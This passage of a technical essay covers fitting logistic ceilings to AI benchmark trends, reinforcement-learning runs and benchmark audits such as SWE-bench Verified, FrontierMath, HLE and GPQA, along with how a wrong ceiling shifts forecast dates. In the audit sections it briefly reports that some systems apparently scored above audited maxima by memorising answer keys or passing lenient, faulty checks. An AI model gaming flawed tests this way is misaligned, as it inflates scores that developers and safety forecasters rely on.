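Other S-shaped curves give different ceilings. A Gompertz curve, which climbs quickly and then levels off slowly, is steepest at 37 percent of its ceiling. A Weibull curve plotted against the logarithm of time climbs slowly and then levels off quickly, and is steepest at 63 percent. If scores rise fastest at 0.45, the ceiling is 0.71 under the Weibull curve and 1.22 under the Gompertz curve, which is impossible for a pass rate.

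The quality of the fit may not show which curve is right. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how AI agents improve while they work on a task for 12 hours or more, averaged over as many as 134 tasks. On a 100-point scale, the logistic curve in log time had a typical error of 0.390 points, compared with 0.398 for a curve based on the normal distribution, 0.402 for the Gompertz curve and 0.404 for the Weibull curve. A straight line in log time had an error of 0.717, though it has one parameter fewer. The averaged scores do bend, but four curves that place the ceiling differently relative to the bend fit them about equally well.

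All four also level off by construction. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work, where they fit curves to the performance of prompts as they add more components. They assume that the gains run out, and note that "the fitted forms impose rather than test" this. Finding a ceiling this way is therefore no evidence that one exists. To get that evidence, a forecaster has to compare the curve with one that keeps rising, preferably on scores not used to fit either curve.

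### Letting the run continue

Reinforcement learning provides such scores. In this stage of training, a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and whatever led to correct answers becomes more likely. Researchers can measure the pass rate at regular intervals, fit a curve to the first part of the run, and keep training to see whether the pass rate levels off where the curve predicts.

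Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this with runs that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that were not in the training set. The fitted curve was

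p(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the computing used so far. This is the four-parameter logistic curve with x = ln C. The floor is R₀, the pass rate at the start, and the ceiling is A. The slope is B and the midpoint is ln C_mid.

With R₀ known, three parameters remain, and Khatri and colleagues found it hard to fit them all directly. Instead, they paired every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 values of C_mid, fitted only B for each pair, and kept the curve with the smallest squared error. This search finds the best fit for each ceiling, which is nearly everything a profile requires. They also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rose too quickly to follow the curve.

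The ScaleRL paper reports three training runs with the same recipe, done to measure how much the fitted ceiling varies by chance. The ceilings differed by at most 0.015, and the paper adopts 0.02 as its margin of error. Three runs are few for estimating a spread, but the result is plausible because the runs had covered most of the curve's rise. With the parameters reported for this recipe, the curve completes 90 percent of its rise by 8,000 GPU-hours, where the fits stopped, and 97 percent by 16,000, where the runs ended.

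The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the first half, which predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the scores in the second half stayed close to the curve. When they refitted it to the whole run, the ceiling was 0.655.

The second half of the run was a less severe test than its length suggests. According to the fitted parameters, the model had made 93 percent of its total rise by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent by the end, so the forecast covered only about 5 percent of the rise. A straight line against log compute, continuing at the curve's slope at 50,000 GPU-hours, would have predicted about 8 percent instead, a difference of at most 2 percentage points in pass rate. The run confirms that scores were flattening, but it could hardly distinguish a ceiling of 0.645 from one of 0.655.

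Khatri and colleagues tested a longer extrapolation on a second, larger model, Llama-4 Scout. They fitted a curve to its scores up to 16,000 GPU-hours and trained the model to 45,000. The later scores again followed the curve, which had a ceiling of 0.710. The curve had completed about 90 percent of its rise at 16,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent at 45,000.

The choice of curve mattered far more than the choice of run. Researchers who study earlier stages of training usually fit a power law, p = A − D/C^B. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the 100,000-hour run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74, while the logistic curve gave 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right level only when fitted to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours.

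Plotted against log compute, a power law is steepest at the beginning and flattens throughout, so it has no S-bend. It can follow a stretch of nearly steady gains only if its exponent is very small, and it then resembles a straight line with a ceiling far above the data. High on the curve, where C is much larger than C_mid, the logistic formula approaches A − (A − R₀)(C_mid/C)^B, which is itself a power law.

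These successes apply to runs that stay stable. Khatri and colleagues also trained the model with a recipe based on DeepSeek's, and that run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Training can deteriorate because too many answers exceed the length limit, and no parameter of the fitted curve predicts this.

### Runs that end too early

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, started from the same curve and decided against fitting it to most of their runs. They trained small language models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with 36 combinations of model size and amount of earlier training. Few of the runs came near a plateau. Shen and colleagues judged the ceiling "weakly identified" over the range they could afford, and fitted a straight line in log compute instead:

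p(C) = p_ref + b(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here p_ref is the pass rate at a reference amount of computing, C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase.

Their derivation of the line also shows what the data lack. The slope of a logistic curve at a pass rate p is

dp/dx = a(p − c)(d − p)/(d − c)

Data that look straight determine only a level and a slope, but even when the floor is known, the curve has an unknown ceiling, midpoint and slope parameter. Suppose the floor is 0.10 and the pass rate has reached 0.30. If the slope parameter is a, the curve's slope at that point is 0.10a with a ceiling of 0.50 and 0.15a with a ceiling of 0.90. A curve with the lower ceiling and a slope parameter of 1.5 is therefore as steep there as one with the higher ceiling and a slope parameter of 1.

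The line was meant to predict results within the range of the experiment, and it did so adequately. When Shen and colleagues left out each run in turn and predicted it from the model's size and earlier training, the typical error was 0.019. But the line has no upper bound, and it fails on easy puzzles, where the strongest models soon approach a plateau and the fitted slopes are too low.

Shen and colleagues did fit ceilings for their 20-million-parameter models, the only size whose runs reached saturation. The ceilings for the ten runs ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and tended to be higher for models that had learned more from the chess games beforehand. For the larger models, they estimate that finding the ceiling would take about ten times as much reinforcement learning per run.

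Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once on mathematics problems alone and once on mathematics and coding problems. They fitted both a logistic curve and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Up to step 200, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. Across five benchmarks for each run, the line was slightly closer to the data in three of the ten cases.

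The later scores did not consistently favour either form. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run that included coding problems levelled off, and the logistic curve predicted its scores better on several benchmarks and on average. Nothing in the first 200 steps had shown which run would level off. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning, that both forms approximate the true path over a limited range, with an error roughly proportional to the square of the range's width, so both should fit closely over a short range.

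Their fitted ceilings show what weak identification looks like in practice:

- For the run on mathematics alone, the ceiling reached the upper limit of 1 on two benchmarks. On one of these, a coding test called LiveCodeBench, the fitted midpoint was over a million GPU-hours, although the fitted part of the run used only around 4,000.
- On a set of competition mathematics problems, the fitted ceilings were 1 for the run on mathematics alone and 0.904 for the run that included coding. The second run nevertheless had the higher score at step 200, 88.3 percent against 87.4.
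- For the run that included coding, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 0.485 when the horizontal axis was GPU-hours and 0.380 when it was training steps.

If the logarithm of GPU-hours were an exact linear function of the logarithm of steps, switching between the two measures would change the slope and midpoint but not the ceiling. Cheng and colleagues found that the relation was only approximately linear, and in the last result this slight departure was enough to move the ceiling by ten points. The seven other ceilings that stayed below 1 moved by at most three points. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading these values as long-run limits.

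### Removing data from the end

When a run cannot continue, researchers can leave out its last scores, refit the curve and see whether the ceiling changes. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, did this for a model trained to prove a set of 3,323 theorems, partly by practising on easier problems that a copy of the model invented. They fitted a logistic curve to the share of theorems the model had proved at least once. Removing the last 30 percent of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by 1.6 percent. When they refitted the curve to 100 random halves of the data, the ceilings had a standard deviation of 1.1 percent.

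The second test is easier to pass because a random half of the scores still includes some from the very end of the run. The share of theorems proved so far can never fall, so each score is close to its neighbours and dropping half of them removes little information. Deleting the end is a harder test, but less so than it appears, because the curve depends on the logarithm of the amount of computing. The fitted data began at 100,000 attempted proofs and the run went on to about 8 million. On a logarithmic scale, the last 30 percent of the attempts make up only about 8 percent of that range.

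Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 percent with caution and describe fitted ceilings as a supplement to long runs, since nobody can observe the true ceilings. Their own comparisons show why caution is necessary. The full method had a fitted ceiling of 67.1 percent, and a version without the component that judges the invented problems had one of 65.5 percent. Removing the end of the data changes the fitted ceiling by about as much. The full method's lead throughout the run is better evidence that the component helps.

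In *EdgeBench*, curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted average scores up to hour 12 with a typical error below one point for all five models. This extension is also short in log time, at less than one doubling. The result supports using the curve for near-term prediction, but several ceilings could fit so short an extension.

A forecaster can apply the same test to a series of AI models by refitting the curve without the latest one or two models. If the ceiling moves by more than its stated error, that error is too small. A stable ceiling is weaker evidence that the estimate is sound, because a curve with the wrong shape can give the same wrong ceiling several times.

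### One training run and several model generations

Capability forecasts usually rely on successive models, and this makes the ceiling much harder to estimate than in a training run.

The first difference is the amount of data. Khatri and colleagues had about 75 measurements from the part of the long run they fitted. Each averaged 16,000 attempts on the same problems, so its random error was at most 0.4 percentage points. Successive models scatter more widely because they differ in size, training data and the software around them. If the seven models in the running example each deviate from the trend by 5 points in either direction, the standard error of the ceiling is about 0.05. With only the first five models, it would be 0.13. With 75 measurements spread over the same range and a scatter of half a point, it would be about 0.0015.

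Even that last figure would overstate what one run can establish. The ceilings of the three identical ScaleRL runs differed by up to 0.015, about ten times that figure. Measuring a single run more densely reduces the noise around its curve, but measuring how much the curve varies between runs requires more runs. Forecasters can't measure that variation for AI progress because they have only one history and can't rerun it.

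The researchers also know more about a training run than a forecaster knows about a capability trend. They measure the floor at the start, record exactly how much compute they use and keep the test unchanged. Most importantly, they can observe the missing part of the curve by training for longer, whereas a forecaster has to wait for the next models.

The second difference is that the ceiling in a training run is the limit of a particular recipe, and recipes change between generations. Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 0.610 to their standard recipe. Allowing the model to write longer answers raised it to 0.645, and the larger Scout model had a ceiling of 0.710. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, but it made little difference once the 8-billion-parameter model used the full ScaleRL recipe. Khatri and colleagues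 conclude that such fixes matter more in less stable recipes. The earlier runs were also shorter, so less certain fits could explain part of the contrast.

Each model generation in a series follows its own such curve, so the series' scores can keep rising after every individual recipe has levelled off. The series may still have a ceiling, for instance because of wrong answer keys, but it can't be inferred from one training run, however precisely that run's ceiling is estimated. The Scout model overtook the smaller model's best results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and further measurements on the smaller model could not have predicted that.

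## Setting the ceiling from audits and rescaling scores

Scores contain little information about the ceiling until systems reach the plateau, but an evaluator can check the questions for errors before then and estimate the achievable maximum, which is the best score a fully capable system could get. A forecaster can then use that number as the ceiling, d, and estimate only the slope and midpoint from the scores.

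### Rescaling before taking logits

If the floor and ceiling are known, the forecaster can stretch the scores so that they run from 0 to 1:

p' = (p − c)/(d − c)

This extends a formula that the entomologist W. S. Abbott published in 1925 to correct for insects that die without insecticide. If 20 percent die untreated and 60 percent die after spraying, the spray killed (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or half, of the insects that would have survived. Abbott's formula corrects for a floor, and the extended form adds a ceiling. Treutwein and Strasburger use the extended form in *Fitting the psychometric function* to allow for guesses and lapses in perception experiments.

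The logit of the rescaled score is ln((p − c)/(d − p)), which equals a(x − m), so the trend becomes a straight line again. In the running example, the raw logits follow a curve, but the rescaled logits rise by 1 every half-year, from −2 at year −1 to 4 at year 2.

### How an audit becomes a ceiling

Suppose a benchmark marks the right answer wrong on a share e of its questions. A system that answers every question correctly then scores 1 − e, so if an audit finds e = 0.10, the highest achievable score is 0.90.

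Auditors usually report the share of questions with any flaw, which can be much larger than e because a right answer to a flawed question may still be marked correct. One physics question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, misused a technical term and contained an error in a formula. According to a post by one of the test's creators, published by NYU, a physicist could still tell which option was correct. Other flaws make a question too lenient. If the hidden checks for a programming task cover only part of the requested feature, an incomplete solution passes, but so does a complete one.

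If a share f of the questions are flawed and a fully capable system passes a share g of those anyway, the achievable maximum is

d = 1 − f(1 − g)

If a fraction f = 0.20 of the questions are flawed, the ceiling is 0.80 if the system passes none of them and 0.90 if it passes half. Auditors seldom estimate g, the fraction of flawed questions that the system passes. They can also miss errors outside the questions, such as an automatic grader rejecting a correct answer because of its format.

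Sampling adds uncertainty. If an auditor checks 100 random questions and finds ten on which a correct answer is scored as wrong, the 95 percent interval for e runs from about 0.055 to 0.174, so the ceiling could be from about 0.83 to 0.94. Finding 40 such errors in a sample of 400 would narrow the ceiling's range to 0.87–0.93. Checking every question removes the sampling error, but reviewers can still make mistakes.

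Many auditors don't sample at random, because errors are easier to find among questions that systems get wrong. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses statistical patterns in models' results to choose questions for experts to review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84 percent of the questions it flagged were problematic. Choosing questions this way saves experts a lot of time, but the error rate among flagged questions does not apply to the rest of the test.

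### Audits of programming tests

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, has had two audits with quite different results. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved. They checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. If the same share of all 85 tasks is invalid, about 6 percent of the test has errors. Extending that rate to tasks that only one or two systems had solved raises the estimate to 10 percent. They settled on an error rate of 5 to 10 percent, which implies a ceiling between 0.90 and 0.95.

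In February 2026 OpenAI published a larger audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138, or 59.4 percent. The model had consistently solved the other 362 tasks in the test, so working solutions clearly pass those. The flawed tasks therefore make up 16.4 percent of the whole test, which implies a maximum of about 0.84. Applying the 59.4 percent rate to the whole test would give a maximum of 0.41, which is too low because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently.

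The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so a ceiling of 0.84 looked plausible. Less than two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent. Even if it solved all 418 other tasks, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82 that the engineers had called extremely difficult or impossible. Memorisation may explain many of these passes, since OpenAI had found that the leading models could reproduce parts of the test. The engineers may also have been too strict. Either way, a forecaster who had fixed the ceiling at 0.84 could not have placed the new score on the curve.

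There was already other evidence that 0.84 was too low. In a review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions had capped scores near 80 percent, partly because 87 percent of the problems it ran had been solved by at least one model. The share of questions that any system has passed is a useful check on an audit, because a pass shows that a question can be passed. But this share overstates what an honest solver could achieve if some passes came from memorised answers or lenient checks.

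The achievable maximum also depends on the computers that run the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that 16 of the 500 tasks did not run reliably on Epoch AI's systems, for example because they needed network access. If Epoch AI had kept these tasks and all 16 had always failed, the maximum would have been 3.2 points lower. But models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once in other evaluators' runs, so most of those failures came from the setup rather than the tasks.

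OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test whose public part has 731 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that advice after a second audit. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the checks and read the surrounding code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 (27.4 percent of the public tasks) were broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1 percent) as broken. These counts imply maximum scores of 73 and 66 percent, but the best system had already scored 80.3 percent.

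Lenient checks explain part of the discrepancy. The agents judged them the main problem in 4.1 percent of the tasks, and the engineers in 9.4 percent. Lenient checks never reject a correct solution, so a forecaster should not count these tasks when lowering the ceiling. The two reviews then give similar ceilings, 0.77 and 0.75. The best score is still higher than both. By the engineers' count, the system with that score must have passed at least a fifth of the tasks they considered unfair to a correct solution.

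These audits matter for safety thresholds as well as for product comparisons. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified as one measure of progress in autonomous software engineering, which it tracks and forecasts under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

### Audits of science and mathematics tests

The estimated error rate for FrontierMath grew more than eightfold. Mathematicians reviewed a random subsample of the problems a second time, and Epoch AI found errors needing correction in about one in 20, which implies a ceiling of at least 0.95. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. In June it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the test.

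The figure for fatal errors is the better basis for the ceiling and implies a maximum of about 0.67. Treating all 147 problems as impossible would lower it to 0.58. A gap this wide suggests that the earlier reviewers overlooked many errors, although a small subsample can be unrepresentative by chance. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7 percent, well below all three maximums, so no one could have learned from the scores that the first estimate was wrong.

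Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question, with AI models as a cross-check. They approved 668 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. One of the models they tested had scored 40 percent on the original version, so the share of questions approved without changes, 27 percent, is too low to be the ceiling.

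Many of the repairs changed only a question's worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. Zhai and colleagues report separate results for questions where they changed the problem or the answer. For five of seven models, the gain on the whole test was 26 percent as large as the gain on those questions, so those questions must make up about 26 percent of the set. If right answers to all of them had been marked wrong before the repairs, the maximum score would have been 0.74.

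The same results suggest roughly how many of the flawed questions still accepted a correct answer. Models scored between 8 and 20 percent on these questions before the repairs and between 43 and 52 percent afterwards. Each model's first score was between a sixth and two-fifths of its second. If a fully capable system would also have passed that share of the unrepaired questions, the maximum rises to between 0.78 and 0.84. This estimate is crude because some repairs made questions easier and some of the early passes may have matched a wrong answer key.

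The 689 unresolved questions add more uncertainty than the repaired ones. If the right answers to all of them were also marked wrong, the maximum could be as low as 0.46. The best scores among the models R&D World (2026) compared were 59.0 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with them, so many of the unresolved questions are probably sound.

The ceiling also depends on the rules reviewers use to flag a question. Of these, HLE's chemistry and biology questions are the closest to what evaluations of biological and chemical risk test. FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, found that 29 percent of them had answers that conflicted with published research. HLE's developers then had experts review a similar set and reported disagreement on about 18 percent, or 25 percent when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The implied ceiling is 0.71, 0.82 or 0.75, depending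 on which rule the forecaster accepts.

GPQA used agreement between experts instead of an audit. Experts answered one another's questions, and their answers matched the key 65 percent of the time. In a quarter of the mismatches, the expert admitted or described a mistake, and counting these as agreement raises the rate to 74 percent. The NYU post proposes this figure as a ceiling for the full collection. The commonly used Diamond subset contains only questions that both experts got right, or that one got right while the other made a clear mistake. Experts can still match the key for the wrong reason, so the post gives a range of 74 to 100 percent for the share of sound Diamond questions, with a guess near the top.

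Later scores support the guess. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3 percent, by GPT-6 Astra, which is about seven wrong answers out of 198. According to the post, however, a system that scores above the true ceiling may be gaining points by predicting the question writers' mistakes.

The table compares the audits, treating every question they counted as flawed as impossible to pass.

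| Test | Auditor | Flawed questions | Implied maximum | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Brand and Denain | 5–10% | 0.90–0.95 | 0.939 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 16.4% | 0.84 | 0.939 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, with AI agents | 27.4% | 0.73 | 0.803 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, with engineers | 34.1% | 0.66 | 0.803 |
| FrontierMath before its revision | Epoch AI | 42% | 0.58 | 0.407 (end of 2025) |
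| HLE | Zhai and colleagues | about 26%, plus unresolved questions | 0.74 or less | 0.647 (June 2026) |
| GPQA Diamond | NYU | 0–26% | 0.74–1 | 0.963 |

Systems scored above the maximum implied by each of OpenAI's counts. Both programming tests come from public code that developers also use for training, so systems have more opportunity to learn which answers a faulty check accepts. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private. An audit of a private test is therefore more likely to give a ceiling that systems don't exceed, provided the reviewers find the errors.

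### Noise near the ceiling

Even with the right ceiling, rescaling magnifies the noise in high scores. If a score p has standard error s, the standard error of its rescaled logit is approximately

s(d − c)/((p − c)(d − p))

The last factor in the denominator is the distance to the ceiling. A score of 0.88 on 500 questions has a standard error of 0.0145. That is 0.14 logits if the ceiling is 1, but 0.74 logits if the ceiling is 0.90, because the score is then only 0.02 below it.

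The next table shows rescaled logits and their standard errors for three scores on a test of 500 questions with no guessing. An audit that finds ten errors in 100 questions gives a range of ceilings from 0.83 to 0.94, and the table uses both ends of that range and a middle value of 0.90.

| Score | Ceiling 1 | Ceiling 0.94 | Ceiling 0.90 | Ceiling 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 ± 0.09 | 0.13 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.10 | 0.42 ± 0.11 |
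| 0.80 | 1.39 ± 0.11 | 1.74 ± 0.15 | 2.08 ± 0.20 | 3.28 ± 0.62 |
| 0.88 | 1.99 ± 0.14 | 2.69 ± 0.26 | 3.78 ± 0.74 | no logit |

Fitting an ordinary least-squares line to the logits gives every point the same weight. With a ceiling of 0.90, the score of 0.88 should get only about a thirtieth of the weight it would get with a ceiling of 1. The newest and best systems usually score near the ceiling, and they sit at the end of the line, where an error changes the slope most.

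Weighting each point by its precision helps, but the errors are also lopsided. For a system whose true pass rate is 0.88, an observed score one standard error too high raises the logit by 1.3, while one that is one standard error too low reduces it by only 0.6. The system also has about a 9 percent chance of scoring 0.90 or more, where the rescaled logit is undefined.

Leaving out scores at or above the ceiling biases the trend downward, because systems near the ceiling are then included only when their measured scores happen to fall below it. Moving those scores to just below the ceiling is arbitrary. With a ceiling of 0.9, a score capped at 0.899 has a rescaled logit of 6.8 and one capped at 0.8999 has a logit of 9.1, although the caps differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

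An error in the ceiling is harder to remove than sampling error. In the table, the logit of a score of 0.80 varies from 1.74 to 3.28 across the audit's range of ceilings, a difference many times the sampling error at a ceiling of 0.94. Testing more systems or adding more attempts reduces the noise in the scores but doesn't correct the ceiling error, which affects every score.

### Repairing the test

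Correcting or removing faulty questions brings the achievable maximum closer to 1, so the forecaster has less to rescale, but it is expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, with roughly two hours of paid work per question at almost $100 an hour, and careful repairs need the same kind of specialists.

The old scores then need updating. If only the answer key was wrong, evaluators can regrade saved answers, but if the question has changed, they have to run every earlier system again. After FrontierMath's revision, Epoch AI reran a selection of notable models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. A trend that mixes scores from the two versions would show a jump unrelated to capability.

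Removing questions takes less work than repairing them but can change what the test measures. Among the HLE questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues' reviewers reached a verdict on nearly all the answers in mathematics and biology, but left two-thirds to three-quarters unresolved in physics, engineering and the humanities. Dropping every unresolved question would therefore give mathematics and biology more weight in the exam.

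A repaired test can still have a ceiling below 1. SWE-bench Verified was the product of a repair. To select its 500 tasks, 93 software developers helped screen 1,699 candidates, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI's later audit still found that 82 of the 500 were flawed.

### Dropping high scores

A forecaster who can't repair the test can leave out scores near the ceiling, where the logits are noisiest and depend most on the assumed value of d. The forecaster should choose which systems to leave out by release date or by their results on another test, rather than by their observed scores on this one. Dropping every score above 0.85, for example, would keep a system whose true pass rate is 0.85 only when it scored low by chance, which would make the trend look flatter than it is.

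The larger drawback is that only high scores can show that the ceiling is wrong. Without Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9 percent, the audit-based ceiling of 84 percent for SWE-bench Verified would still look reasonable.

### Fitting the raw scores

The forecaster can avoid rescaled logits by fitting the four-parameter curve directly to the raw scores, comparing each observed number of passes with the number the curve predicts. A score slightly above the ceiling is then not a problem. If the ceiling is 0.90, a score of 0.91 on 500 questions is less than one standard error above the highest possible prediction, a gap that chance could easily explain. But a score of 0.939 with a ceiling of 0.84 is about six standard errors too high, and the poor fit reveals a mistake that capping the score would have hidden.

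Treutwein and Strasburger note that a model with an unknown ceiling is no longer linear after a logit transformation, so standard logit regression cannot estimate it. Researchers have to search for its parameters numerically instead. This was an obstacle when they fitted curves by hand, but a modern computer can do it in almost no time.

### Putting a prior on the ceiling

Anyone fitting raw scores must still choose whether to fix the ceiling or estimate it. Treutwein and Strasburger note that fixing a parameter is the same as giving it an infinitely narrow prior, which assumes complete knowledge of its value. Leaving it free treats every value as equally likely, including nonsensical ones. They recommend a prior between these extremes, and for human observers they suggest one that favours lapse rates from 0 to 5 percent.

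An audit of an AI test can supply the prior for its ceiling. Treutwein and Strasburger use the beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that work like counts of successes and failures. If a forecaster starts with a flat prior and an audit finds errors in 10 of 100 questions, the ceiling has a beta distribution with parameters 91 and 11, a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.03.

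The prior supplies most of the information about the ceiling while scores are still climbing. With the first five models in the running example, adding the audit reduces the ceiling's standard error from 0.076 to about 0.028. With seven models, the last two of them on the plateau, adding the audit reduces it only from 0.023 to about 0.018. If the audit and the plateau disagree, the estimate gradually moves toward the plateau as scores accumulate, which cannot happen when the ceiling is fixed.

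The prior should usually be wider than the audit's sampling error. Reviewers disagreed by 11 points about HLE's chemistry and biology questions, and a narrow prior centred on FrontierMath's early error rate would have almost ruled out the maximum score implied by the later review. The prior should extend below the audited value because an audit measures only errors in the test, and the curve's ceiling may be lower if capable systems make occasional mistakes. It should also extend above that value when systems may have memorised the answer key or when the auditors counted flaws that don't prevent a correct answer.

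## How a wrong ceiling shifts a crossing date

An audit that finds ten faulty questions in a sample of 100 puts the ceiling between about 0.83 and 0.94. The effect of that uncertainty on a forecast depends on where the slope and midpoint come from, because a fitting program adjusts both to suit the ceiling it is given. In the running example, the true ceiling is 0.90, the slope is 2 per year, and systems reach the threshold of 0.80 at 1.04 years after the midpoint. Assuming a ceiling of 1 makes the forecast date for that threshold too early if all the scores so far are low, but it can make dates too late once the scores reach the plateau.

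### When the slope and midpoint are known

Suppose the forecaster already knows the slope and midpoint, perhaps from a repaired version of the same test, and is unsure only about the ceiling. With a floor of 0, the crossing date is

t* = m + (1/a) ln(τ/(d − τ))

Ceilings of 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1 give crossing dates of 1.39, 1.04, 0.84 and 0.69 years. Lowering the ceiling from 1 to 0.90 delays the crossing by 0.35 years, and so does lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85, because each change halves the gap between the ceiling and the threshold. Halving the gap always adds (ln 2)/a to the date. If the gap is only 0.02, lowering the ceiling by one point halves it.

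The derivative of the date with respect to the ceiling shows the same thing:

∂t*/∂d = −1/(a(d − τ))

At a ceiling of 0.90, the derivative of the crossing date with respect to the ceiling is −5 years, so an error of one percentage point in the ceiling moves the date by 0.05 years, or 18 days. The same error moves the date by about 37 days at a ceiling of 0.85 and by half a year close to 0.81.

At the ends of the audit's range, the formula gives a crossing date of 0.87 years with a ceiling of 0.94, which is 0.17 years too early, and 1.64 years with a ceiling of 0.83, which is 0.60 years too late.

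### When all the scores are low

More often, the forecaster has to estimate the slope and midpoint from the scores. Scores from well below the midpoint do not determine the ceiling, because a shift in the midpoint can compensate for a different ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) likewise found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when it fitted simulated logistic growth data that lacked late observations.

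If the forecaster assumes a ceiling d' instead of the true d, the fit moves the midpoint to

m' = m + (1/a) ln(d'/d)

Putting d' and m' into the formula for the crossing date and subtracting the true date gives the error:

(1/a) ln((1 − τ/d)/(1 − τ/d'))

With d = 0.90, d' = 1 and τ = 0.80, the error is ½ ln(0.111/0.200), or −0.29 years, so the forecast is about three and a half months too early. This is slightly smaller than the 0.35 years in the previous case because the later midpoint offsets a little of the error. The error would double on a trend half as steep.

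| Assumed ceiling | Date with slope and midpoint known | Date from early scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or less | never | never |
| 0.81 | 2.19 | 2.14 |
| 0.83 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 0.85 | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| 0.90 (true) | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

When the scores reach the midpoint, the program can also adjust the slope, and curves with ceilings of 0.80, 0.90 and 1 still fit almost equally well. The choice of ceiling alone then determines whether and when the curve crosses 0.80. With a ceiling of 1 it crosses after 0.83 years, with a ceiling of 0.90 it crosses after 1.04 years, and with a ceiling of 0.80 it never crosses.

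### When the scores reach the plateau

Now suppose the forecaster fits a straight line by least squares to the raw logits of all seven half-yearly scores from year −1 to year 2, again assuming a ceiling of 1. Because the logits flatten towards the end, the line's slope is 1.42 instead of 2.

The line crosses 0.95 at 2.3 years, although the true curve never reaches that threshold. The forecaster may also care about an ability level rather than a score. If the missing tenth of the test consists of questions with wrong answer keys, systems at an ability of 6 logits solve 99.75 percent of the valid questions. Systems reach that level after 3 years, but the line puts it at 4.5 years.

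The next table shows how these forecasts change as the forecaster adds scores.

| Last score used | Fitted slope | Score of 0.80 (true date 1.04) | Score of 0.95 (truly never) | Ability of 6 logits (true date 3.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1.92 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 3.23 |
| Year 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 1.72 | 3.37 |
| Year 1 | 1.74 | 0.96 | 1.86 | 3.61 |
| Year 1.5 | 1.59 | 1.09 | 2.06 | 3.98 |
| Year 2 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 2.34 | 4.49 |

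The predicted date for 0.80 starts out too early and ends up too late. By then systems have already passed 0.80, so the late date doesn't mislead anyone, but it shows how badly the line fits. For scores that systems have not reached, the line still gives dates that are too early. It puts a score of 0.89 at 1.7 years, but the true date is 2.2 years. At year 2 it predicts a score of 0.92, but the true score is 0.884.

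The date for the ability level moves the other way. It is too late from the start, and each new score pushes it later, because the plateau appears in the fitted line as a slowdown in ability. A developer who relied on the last row would expect a year and a half more to prepare than it has.

Better methods of fitting don't remove the error as long as the ceiling stays at 1. Maximum likelihood gives less weight to the noisy logits near the top, but it still yields a slope of 1.46 and puts the ability level at 4.3 years. The error comes from the same flattening that raised METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 9 hours to 12, except that here the failures are at the end of a time series.

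### When the ceiling is too low

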